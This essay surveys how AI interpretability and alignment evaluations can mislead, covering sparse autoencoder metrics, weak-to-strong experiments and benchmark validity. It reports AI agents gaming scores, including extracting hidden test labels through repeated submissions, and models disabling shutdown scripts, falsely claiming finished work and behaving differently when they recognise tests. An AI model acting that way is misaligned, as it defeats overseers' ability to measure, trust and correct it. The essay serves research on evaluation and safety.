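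Suppose an activation vector is x = (3, 4) and the decoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The features (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both reconstruct x exactly. The penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the second. But the loss doesn't depend on which of these directions the network uses.

Researchers usually report three scores:

- *Variance explained* is 1 minus the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average.
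- *L0* is the number of features active at once. Fewer are easier to read.
- *Automated interpretability* tests whether a feature has an accurate label. A language model reads the passages where the feature is most active and writes a description, such as "math expressions". A model then uses only that description to predict which new passages activate the feature. If half of them do, guessing scores 0.5.

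*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used automated ratings of this kind as evidence that its method worked, and found that its features scored higher than those from simpler methods. Much of the follow-up work tried to improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity.

An average interpretability score can be misleading because it counts rare and common features equally, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in March 2025. If 99 of every 100 features score 0.95 but are each active on only one token in 10,000, while the last scores 0.55 and is active on every token, the plain average is about 0.95. Weighting each feature by how often it is active lowers the average to 0.55, which is closer to what someone reading the features on an ordinary sentence would find.

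### Good reconstruction without the right features

One way to test whether an autoencoder finds the true features is to generate synthetic data in which those features are known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses data built from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active in each example. The researchers trained four kinds of autoencoder on this data, gave each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, and checked how many of the true directions it recovered.

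When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to happen in real networks, all four methods explained about 71 per cent of the variance. An evaluation based on that measure would have rated them equal. But three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, almost all common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so the task was possible. Another method, BatchTopK, came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions, though it explained about two-thirds of the variance. Made-up data leaves out the correlations between concepts in real text, but Korznikov and colleagues argue that these correlations would only make the task harder.

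### Readable features in a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind Adebayo's first test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and made copies with random weights of about the same magnitude as the trained ones. They then trained autoencoders on both the originals and the copies, and scored 100 features from each.

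They also built a control that replaced each token in the trained model's input with new random noise every time it appeared. The control's activations don't correspond to particular words, and its scores were near chance, as they should be. But for the largest model, the scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained one. The gap was wider for small models, which fits an earlier finding that interpretability scores distinguish trained from random models when the models have a single layer.

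One plausible reason is that a random network still receives the same input each time a given word appears. Its layers scramble that input fairly consistently, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to the word, and a description naming the word will predict well when the feature is active. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in the trained network became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas.

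So the autoencoders did find something different in the trained network, but the standard score mostly didn't reflect it. The labels on the random network may be accurate, but they can't describe anything learned, because that network had learned nothing.

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. One baseline had random decoder directions that never changed. Another had a random encoder, which largely fixed what each feature would respond to. A third started with random directions that training could change only slightly. They report in their summary that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90), on identifying concepts with a single feature (0.69 and 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 and 0.72). In an editing test, researchers might swap features so that the model's output places Paris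 in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

The closest matches come mainly from the third baseline, which is not as random as it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. A direction that starts at right angles to a true one can still turn until the cosine between them is 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That leaves plenty of room for learning. The fully frozen baselines are a stricter control:

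| Score | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Identifying a concept with one feature | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

Reconstruction and editing scores separate these baselines from a trained autoencoder. Interpretability scores also separate the frozen encoder from it, since only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7. The single-feature test hardly separates the baselines from the trained autoencoder, probably because a few of the tens of thousands of features will match almost any concept by chance. This is the selection effect from the example of the hundred methods, on a larger scale.

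### Detecting harmful requests

If a sparse autoencoder really finds the concepts in a model, it should help with a practical task with a right answer. Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful user requests to a chatbot. They expected a detector built on a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar requests, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

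The rival method was a *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activations and learns the weights from labelled examples. The training set had 4,046 requests. Some of the harmful requests included *jailbreaks*, wording meant to get past a model's safeguards. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. Another 3,850 requests came from other sources and used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

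The measure was the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training set. Detectors using about 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar requests, though the team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

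Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This lowered the share of pairs the probe ranked correctly by about 0.001 in training and by 0.048 on the unfamiliar requests, where it ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000. The reconstruction had lost information that mattered for this task, and a test on familiar requests would not have revealed the loss.

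*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result across a broader set of 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to recognising basketball players. It compared two hypothetical practitioners, one who had only standard methods and one who could also use autoencoder features. For each task, each practitioner tried the available methods, kept the one that did best on validation data and applied it to test data. The second practitioner chose autoencoder features for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than the first.

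Large, clean datasets may leave little for an autoencoder to add, so the tests also covered small datasets, unbalanced ones, wrong labels and altered test examples. The autoencoder's features gave no overall advantage in any of these conditions. In one task, a feature for "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

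The choice of baseline made a large difference. Autoencoder features beat the baseline on 2.2 per cent of tasks when both methods used only the last token of each text. They won on 19.6 per cent when only they could use every token, and on 8.7 per cent when the baseline could too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* acknowledges that promising results had fooled the researchers until they looked for a stronger baseline.

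Smith's team gave less priority to research on sparse autoencoders after these results and similar ones elsewhere, though it did not call them useless.

### Discovering a concept instead of detecting it

Detecting a known concept may be the wrong test of an autoencoder. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued in reply to Smith and colleagues that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better detectors. He argued that the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few meaningful concepts, not whether the autoencoder found the right concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly call their own tests a proxy.

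A linear probe also needs someone to know what to look for and label examples of it, while an autoencoder doesn't. This helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the autoencoder features that best separated their harmful and harmless examples seemed to respond to question marks. They then noticed that only the harmless set contained questions, and they corrected the data before training either kind of detector. Without that correction, the linear probe would probably have learned the same accidental pattern.

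Tools used for discovery also need to be compared with strong baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that exposed many wrong labels in a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. An ordinary linear probe could also find such errors, although the feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. Marks acknowledges that searching the training data by meaning also worked well in an exercise where researchers had to uncover a model's hidden goal.

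He sees more promise in cases where nobody can collect the right labels. In one experiment, a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies had come to rely on gender. Researchers removed the features related to gender without needing examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. A subtler bias might not have such a simple fix.

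Newer designs may also do better, but the evidence is mixed. Smith and colleagues were encouraged by Matryoshka autoencoders, which reduce absorption, a fault where a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature has taken over. But this design was among the three that recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions in the made-up data. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight but not statistically significant improvement on their tasks.

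Researchers still use automated ratings. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) builds sparsity into the language model itself and reports an interpretability score of 0.866, compared with 0.565 for an ordinary dense model and 0.667 for a dense model of the same width. This is good evidence that sparsity makes the labels more accurate. To show that the labels describe something the model learned, the trained model would also have to score higher than the same sparse model with random weights.

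### Choosing the proxy for its link to a goal

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposed a different way for the team to choose its tests. It accepts that researchers can rarely study the systems they care about, because most of those systems do not exist yet. It recommends that they first state a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and then choose a *proxy task* that they can carry out on current models. A proxy task is good if success on it would make them believe they were closer to the goal. Researchers who follow this method in effect make a validity argument before they begin the work.

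Reconstruction error fails this test. The team spent much of 2024 reducing it, but could not say what a lower but nonzero error would let anyone do. The team learned more from tasks such as detecting harmful requests, even though the results were disappointing.

The proposal's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The usual tests found no misbehaviour, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers compared the model's activations on a contrasting pair of prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Autoencoder features did no better than this much simpler method. The goal is to stop future models from acting differently under test, and the proxy task is to do this with a current model.

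A proxy task can also be to predict how a model will behave. While solving maths problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They predicted that stating the priority clearly would stop the behaviour, and the model then complied every time. The explanation may not cover every model, since other researchers found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown.

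DeepMind warns that Goodhart's law applies to these tasks too. For instance, a lie detector could get a perfect score by catching models that write "I should lie now", yet miss models that deceive more carefully. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, describes this as the main risk of the approach.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers who measure progress by whether they can change a model's behaviour will stop trying to understand the network. The Sonnet example gives this some support, because the method worked even though the researchers understood little about what was happening inside the model. DeepMind answers that a task can test understanding directly, such as finding a hidden goal without being told what it is. Other critics doubt that scientists can foresee which work will matter, a dispute that extends well beyond interpretability.

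Jack Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic team behind the Sonnet work, prefers to explore freely and use an objective task only as a final check. The Sonnet result shows one advantage of that order. If the researchers had tried directions until misbehaviour rose, they could easily have picked one that caused misbehaviour. Instead, they optimised only for how well a direction suppressed the model's awareness of being tested and measured misbehaviour afterwards, which makes the 8 per cent more credible. The direction could still contain something that causes misbehaviour, which DeepMind thinks unlikely but lists as a possibility that researchers need to check.

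## Alignment methods tested on today's models

The target problem in AI alignment is to make systems that are more capable than their overseers act as the overseers intend. Nobody has a direct test of this. As Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, people can't safely put an advanced system where it could do serious harm to see what it does. They may also be unable to judge its work, such as whether a million lines of complicated code it wrote are safe to run. Every experiment therefore uses a proxy problem, usually with current models and tasks that people know how to grade.

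### A weak model as the teacher

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential proxy that replaces the human overseer with a small language model and the future system with a larger one. The OpenAI team reasoned that a large model already knows a lot about many tasks, so even flawed teaching from the small model might draw that knowledge out. But the large model might also learn to copy the small model's mistakes.

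The experiment has three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak score.
2. Train the large model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The result is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

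If the weak teacher scores 60, the student scores 72 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that copied all of its teacher's answers would score 60 and have a PGR of 0.

The PGR is unstable when the gap is small. In this example, a one-point error in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.05, but if the ceiling were 64, the same error would change it by 0.25. Measuring the ceiling also requires correct answers, which nobody will have for tasks beyond human judgement, so a PGR couldn't be calculated on the target problem itself.

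Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, a task that developers use in training real chatbots.

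Some simple methods helped, though none worked in every setting. One rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Training a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one, helped on chess puzzles.

### How the proxy differs from the target

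Burns and colleagues described two ways in which their proxy may be easier than the target problem:

- *Copying mistakes*: future models will probably be very good at predicting what a human would say, so they could easily learn to repeat human errors. The students had no comparable practice in imitating small models, and the larger students copied their teachers' errors less often than the smaller ones did.
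- *Leaked knowledge*: the students had already read human writing about many of the tasks, such as simple science questions. No such writing exists for abilities beyond the human level, and those abilities may be harder to draw out.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports a first attempt to check the second difference, using image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. AlexNet, an older image classifier, was the teacher, and the student models still did much better than AlexNet. The paper also suggests having schoolchildren supervise the strongest models, to see whether human teachers give similar results.

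If both differences make the proxy easier, a failure on it is stronger evidence about the target than a success. Recovering only a tenth of the gap on chatbot preferences is a reason to doubt that the same simple training would work on the harder problem. A PGR of 0.8 on language tasks is weaker evidence that it would work, because that result may depend on what makes the proxy easy. Burns and colleagues interpreted their results similarly. They expected ordinary training on human feedback to work poorly for superhuman models without further research, and presented their improvements as proofs of concept.

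### AI agents that raise the score

Research is easier to automate when a computer can score the results with a single number. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The teacher and student were small open-weight models, and the task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

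Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

Both figures come from a test set whose labels the agents could not see. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set work as a validation set, which people use to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore the best of many attempts and probably too high, as the top score among a hundred methods would be.

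Tasks that the agents had not worked on provide a better check. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding problems, adjusting only the settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method's PGR was 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it was about double that of the human-tuned methods. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much weaker there.

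The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the system that Anthropic uses to train its products. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, so the best method may never have been tested at that scale. They suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude. This single null result is weak evidence that the agents' ideas fail on large models, but nobody has yet shown that they work there.

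### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving even the proxy problem. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. In coding, where the task was to judge whether a program was correct, an agent ran the programs and read off the results. Other agents trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the version that happened to score highest.

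The agents also extracted hidden labels from the score. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the weak score is 60 per cent and the ceiling is 80. An agent submits its answers, changes one of them and submits again. Accuracy rises by 0.1 points and the PGR by 0.005 if the new answer is right, and both fall by those amounts if it is wrong, so the agent learns the correct answer either way. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of.

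None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the set-up, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the entries that relied on cheating.

Tricks that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also worked on test questions from a different source, presumably because those questions had the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

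### Ten failures that people can already measure

A later project dealt with misbehaviour more directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten problems that already have public benchmarks. These include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model.

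The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. A method that closes 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent can't score well by neglecting one of them. This precaution seems worthwhile, because methods that agents had optimised on just one benchmark did not generalise.

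Several evaluations were "held out" in different senses:

| Evaluation | Did the agents see their scores? | Did the researchers use it to choose a method? |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks to improve | Yes | Yes |
| One further benchmark per problem | No | Yes, when choosing which method to test further |
| Petri, an automated audit | No | No |

On the further benchmark, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten problems. The researchers then chose the leading method that did best on that benchmark and audited it with Petri, which simulates situations meant to provoke misbehaviour, in conversations of up to five turns. The retrained models did better than the originals on almost every problem and conversation length. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because nobody had chosen a method by its audit results. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7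 times as large.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This is closer to the target problem because a weaker system was improving a stronger one. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. But this time the agent was optimising for the audit itself, so there is no independent check on the 65 per cent figure.

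Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. The true number could be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cases. The agents also outscored ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. However, each researcher had at most eight hours and no chance to revise, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

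Another version of the paper has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the experiments support the narrower claim about "well-characterized" failures. People can recognise all ten problems when they occur, but the target problem includes failures that overseers may not recognise. Chen and colleagues say that their evaluations are only proxies for behaviour in real use, and that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

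### When a model recognises the test

A language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. The test results would then show only how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a joint study with OpenAI that ran into this problem. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider rules against scheming (covertly pursuing goals that nobody intended) before they act. OpenAI reports that covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of tests for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

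After the training, the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The share rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent for o4-mini. Inserting or deleting such remarks changed the rate of covert actions, so recognising a test affects what these models do.

A rough calculation shows how much of the improvement these remarks could explain. Suppose that o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share r of tests, regardless of what they contain. Then

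measured rate = (1 − r) × rate in unrecognised tests

Before training, r was 0.023 and the measured rate was 13 per cent, so the rate in unrecognised tests was about 13.3 per cent. If training's only effect had been to raise r to 0.045, the measured rate would have fallen only to 12.7 per cent. For recognition alone to bring it down to 0.4 per cent, o3 would have to recognise 97 per cent of the tests and almost never mention it.

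Therefore, o3's stated recognition that it was being tested explains very little of the fall. Unstated recognition could explain more, but counting o3's remarks can't detect it. OpenAI accepts that recognition may have distorted the results, and says that rare but serious failures remained.

Recognition can also increase without safety training. In a separate OpenAI training run aimed only at capability, it rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. A test that worked on one model may therefore be less informative about the next, even if nobody has trained the new model to pass it.

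One response is to suppress test recognition inside the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues instead rejected any method that made the model more likely to recognise tests. Rejecting such methods stops the agents from succeeding by making a model better at recognising tests, but it does not remove the recognition the model already had.

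### The streetlight dispute

Some researchers think the more basic fault in these experiments is that people chose the problems because they were easy. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) compares the field to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He claims that most alignment researchers work on tractable problems instead of the ones that could decide whether humanity survives.

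He suggests two causes. The first is selection. In his example, Alice works on how to get a model to report what it knows, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for another field. Bob works on an easier problem and soon has small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

In a made-up example, 100 people start on the hard problem and 100 on the easy one. Each year, half of the first group and a tenth of the second leave. After three years, about 12 people are still on the hard problem and 73 on the easy one, so 85 per cent of the field works on the easy problem although nobody has changed their mind about which matters more.

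The second cause is what Wentworth calls "flinching away". A newcomer glimpses the core difficulty, sees no way to begin, turns to something easier and then justifies the switch. For instance, she may add an assumption that makes the problem solvable, as the players in Arnold's planning exercise did.

The selection argument is plausible, and it resembles the earlier point that tests on a proxy produce results faster. But as Wentworth acknowledges, it does not show that the easy problems are the wrong ones. The argument about flinching is harder to test, because he holds that people who flinch will always find another justification, so nothing a researcher says in defence of a project could count against his claim. He also assumes that most of the field is looking in the wrong place. For the detailed case, he refers readers to his earlier essays and to Nate Soares's 2022 essay, *How Various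 Plans Miss The Hard Bits Of The Alignment Challenge*.

A critical reviewer commenting under Wentworth's essay argues that much of what he describes is sensible prioritisation, since effort on a problem nobody can make progress on is wasted. A more favourable reviewer finds the idea of flinching insightful, but adds that people can do excellent work by following their curiosity without aiming at the whole problem.

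### Is it easier to check research than to produce it?

If people can check solutions more easily than they can find them, AI systems could do much of the hard research while humans judge the results. Wen and colleagues have some evidence that checking is easier, since they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to propose them. But those methods came with a score, and the agents' tricks show that even a score needs checking.

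Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the advantage extends to the most important judgements, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one. Experts can disagree about such questions and may be systematically wrong. If developers train agents to produce research that reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

Current models already make false claims about their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the developers' 2026 system cards (reports that accompany new models). Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45 per cent of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29 per cent of samples. The testers could count these cases because they knew that the tasks were impossible, but a reviewer of new research has no such knowledge.

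Separate pieces of evidence may also share a flaw. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new system is not scheming, but all depend on the same assumption. Suppose the probability of scheming starts at 50 per cent, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the papers were independent, the ten results together would multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability of scheming would fall to about 0.1 per cent.

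Now add a 10 per cent chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case a scheming system would produce these results just as often as a safe one. The odds of scheming become

0.9 / 1,024 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101 to 1

which is a probability of about 9 per cent. Every paper could be competent and the overall conclusion would still understate the risk by a factor of more than 90. Another ten papers with the same assumption would hardly change the figure.

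### Is work on current models useful anyway?

People already use language models, so a method that makes these models less deceptive or harder to manipulate is valuable now. Burns and colleagues also noted that training GPT-4 with weaker supervision would be useful in itself. For these purposes, the easier problem is the target problem, so there is no need to show that the results apply to future systems.

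This is a good defence of much of the work, but it supports only claims about current models. Wentworth counts it among the justifications people give while also hoping that improved versions of today's systems will solve the harder problem. That hope needs its own support. Bowkis and colleagues analyse automated research that depends on this hope at every step, because each generation of AI helps establish that the next one is safe.

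### Does feedback correct mistaken theories?

Supporters of experiments on tractable problems can point out that, in the history of science, repeated testing has usually corrected errors of judgement. Bowkis and colleagues agree, and use the aether as an example. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through this invisible medium. Experiments and new theory eventually forced them to give up the idea, and few people could have found the error by reflection alone.

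But they argue that alignment lacks a safe way to do this for the final step. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, developers may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Wentworth makes a related point about systems that could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor them. In extreme cases, people could not detect the failure, so they would have no feedback to learn from.

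The experiments so far partly support both positions. The researchers in Wen's study corrected their beliefs after agents cheated in ways they had not foreseen and a promising method brought no clear improvement in a production model. They could do this because they had the right answers. This is evidence that tractable work improves beliefs about methods on problems people can grade, but it does not yet show how far those beliefs apply to problems nobody can grade.

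### Evidence that would move each side

Critics such as Wentworth would have reason to reconsider if success on easier problems repeatedly predicted success on harder ones. For example, researchers could choose a weak-to-strong method on small models, then publish a forecast of its PGR with a much wider gap between teacher and student, on tasks not discussed in the student's training data. If such forecasts proved accurate over several increases in difficulty, it would be more reasonable to expect the trend to continue. The critics' case would be stronger if the PGR fell sharply once students could easily imitate their teachers, or if the agents' best methods also failed to improve production models.

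Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that bear on whether checking is easier. Non-experts would use a proposed oversight method to judge work that only experts can assess reliably. The non-experts stand in for future human overseers, and the experts supply the right answers. The case for handing research to AI systems would be stronger if the non-experts caught most of the serious errors, and weaker if they confidently approved flawed work.

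The most useful evidence about test recognition would come from suppressing it after safety training and then measuring how often the model takes covert actions. If covert actions returned to roughly their old rate, the training would mainly have taught the model to behave well in tests. If the rate stayed low, and the researchers had good evidence that the suppression worked, the improvement would probably be real.

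Those who want more work on the core problem should also say what would count as progress. They could predict, before anyone runs the experiments, which current methods will break as models become more capable and roughly when. Correct predictions would give researchers working on easier problems a strong reason to change direction. If years of direct work led to no such predictions, the case for starting with easier problems would look stronger.

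## Ways to test an evaluation against the harder problem

A team that has to rely on a proxy can still find out how far to trust it. The tests take anywhere from an afternoon to several years, and most look for cases where a method succeeds on the proxy but fails on the target.

### Write the claim before the test

Before running a test, the team writes down what a passing result is supposed to show, which cases that claim covers and what result would count against that claim. For example, a team might claim that its agent writes patches that maintainers would merge, in Python projects it has never seen. The gap between this claim and a test set of famous public projects is easy to see, but it would be much harder to see if the team claimed only that the agent "can program".

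Stating the claim that the evaluation is meant to support is the first step of the validity argument that Freiesleben and Zezulka describe. It should come before the test, because a team that has already seen the score can easily adjust the claim to fit.

Many benchmark builders skip part of this work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 conference papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these papers, 78.2 per cent defined the quality being measured, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, which left about 41 per cent of the papers with a widely accepted definition. Just over half (53.4 per cent) justified their benchmark as a valid measure, and 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or error margins to compare models. These figures are approximate because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately.

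Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist:

1. Define the quality, and say what the definition leaves out.
2. Control for other skills that the task happens to need, such as following a strict answer format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task, not just those that are easy to obtain.
4. If the items come from an older dataset, report its weaknesses.
5. Check whether models may have seen the items in training, and keep some items back.
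6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the errors to see whether they reflect a lack of the quality or something else.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of the quality.

They apply the list to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and judge the problems generally valid for testing school mathematics. But they want more clarity when people use GSM8K to test logical reasoning.

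The checklist takes little effort to fill in, and it can expose a vague claim before anyone runs a test. But a team can complete it and still be wrong. Although the review documents what papers leave out, it does not test whether benchmarks that follow the advice predict real performance better.

### Compare the benchmark with others

Comparing scores across tests can show whether a benchmark measures the quality it is defined to measure. Two tests that measure the same quality should rank people in much the same order (what psychologists call *convergent validity*), and tests of different qualities should agree less (*discriminant validity*).

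*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 language models. The study grouped the benchmarks by what their builders said they measured, then calculated how closely their rankings of the models matched. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks ranked the models so similarly that the scores gave little reason to treat the two as separate qualities. Benchmarks that supposedly measured the same aspect of safety often agreed only weakly. In one comparison, two benchmarks were more likely to agree if both used a language model as the judge than if both covered the same concept.

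The method can also expose a single mislabelled benchmark. BBQ is supposed to measure social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Models' ranking by accuracy on BBQ was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks (the average correlation was 0.15 higher, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues point out that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

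The study took about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. The researchers released their data, so people building a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models with much less computing.

Agreement between benchmarks is weak evidence that either is valid, because both may share a flaw and because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied a standard statistical model to scores from 4,395 language models and found one dominant factor, which seemed mostly to reflect their size. His own method, which accounts for size separately, predicted scores on new tasks somewhat better than an existing method, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Weak agreement is not clear evidence against validity either, since a concept such as safety may have several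 unrelated parts. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should state which capabilities they expect to go together before comparing that theory with the scores.

### Run something that should fail

The team next builds a system that might pass the test without solving the target problem, and runs it as a negative control. If it passes, the test needs to be fixed. Examples of such controls are a program that answers questions about images it never receives and a neural network with random weights.

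The simplest control is code that does nothing. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes tasks in which an agent writes tests for existing code. In one, GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes incoming email. The researchers replaced the whole function with a single line that returns zero, and GPT-5.4's test still passed. The test used a case where the program had already seen every message, so a working function would also return zero and do nothing else.

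More elaborate controls can get past better tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write patches for SWE-bench Verified that passed the existing tests but contained a subtle error, then generated new tests to reject them. Together with tests for code that the existing ones never reached, these strengthened the test suites for 50.2 per cent of the benchmark's 500 problems.

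One of the problems requires changing how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so twenty-five patches by AI agents passed even though they would fail if the password were set as a number.

Yu and colleagues also tried their method on a sample from SWE-bench Pro, where agents scored much lower at the time. The sample's tests needed strengthening about as often, so a benchmark that is harder for models can be just as easy to pass with a wrong answer.

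A do-nothing control takes minutes to build, while a convincing wrong answer takes skill or computing time. The main weakness is that a team can build only the shortcuts it thinks of. It may also misjudge a control, because an unusual patch can turn out to be correct. Yu and colleagues had three language models vote on whether each patch was equivalent to the reference solution, but all three could make the same mistake.

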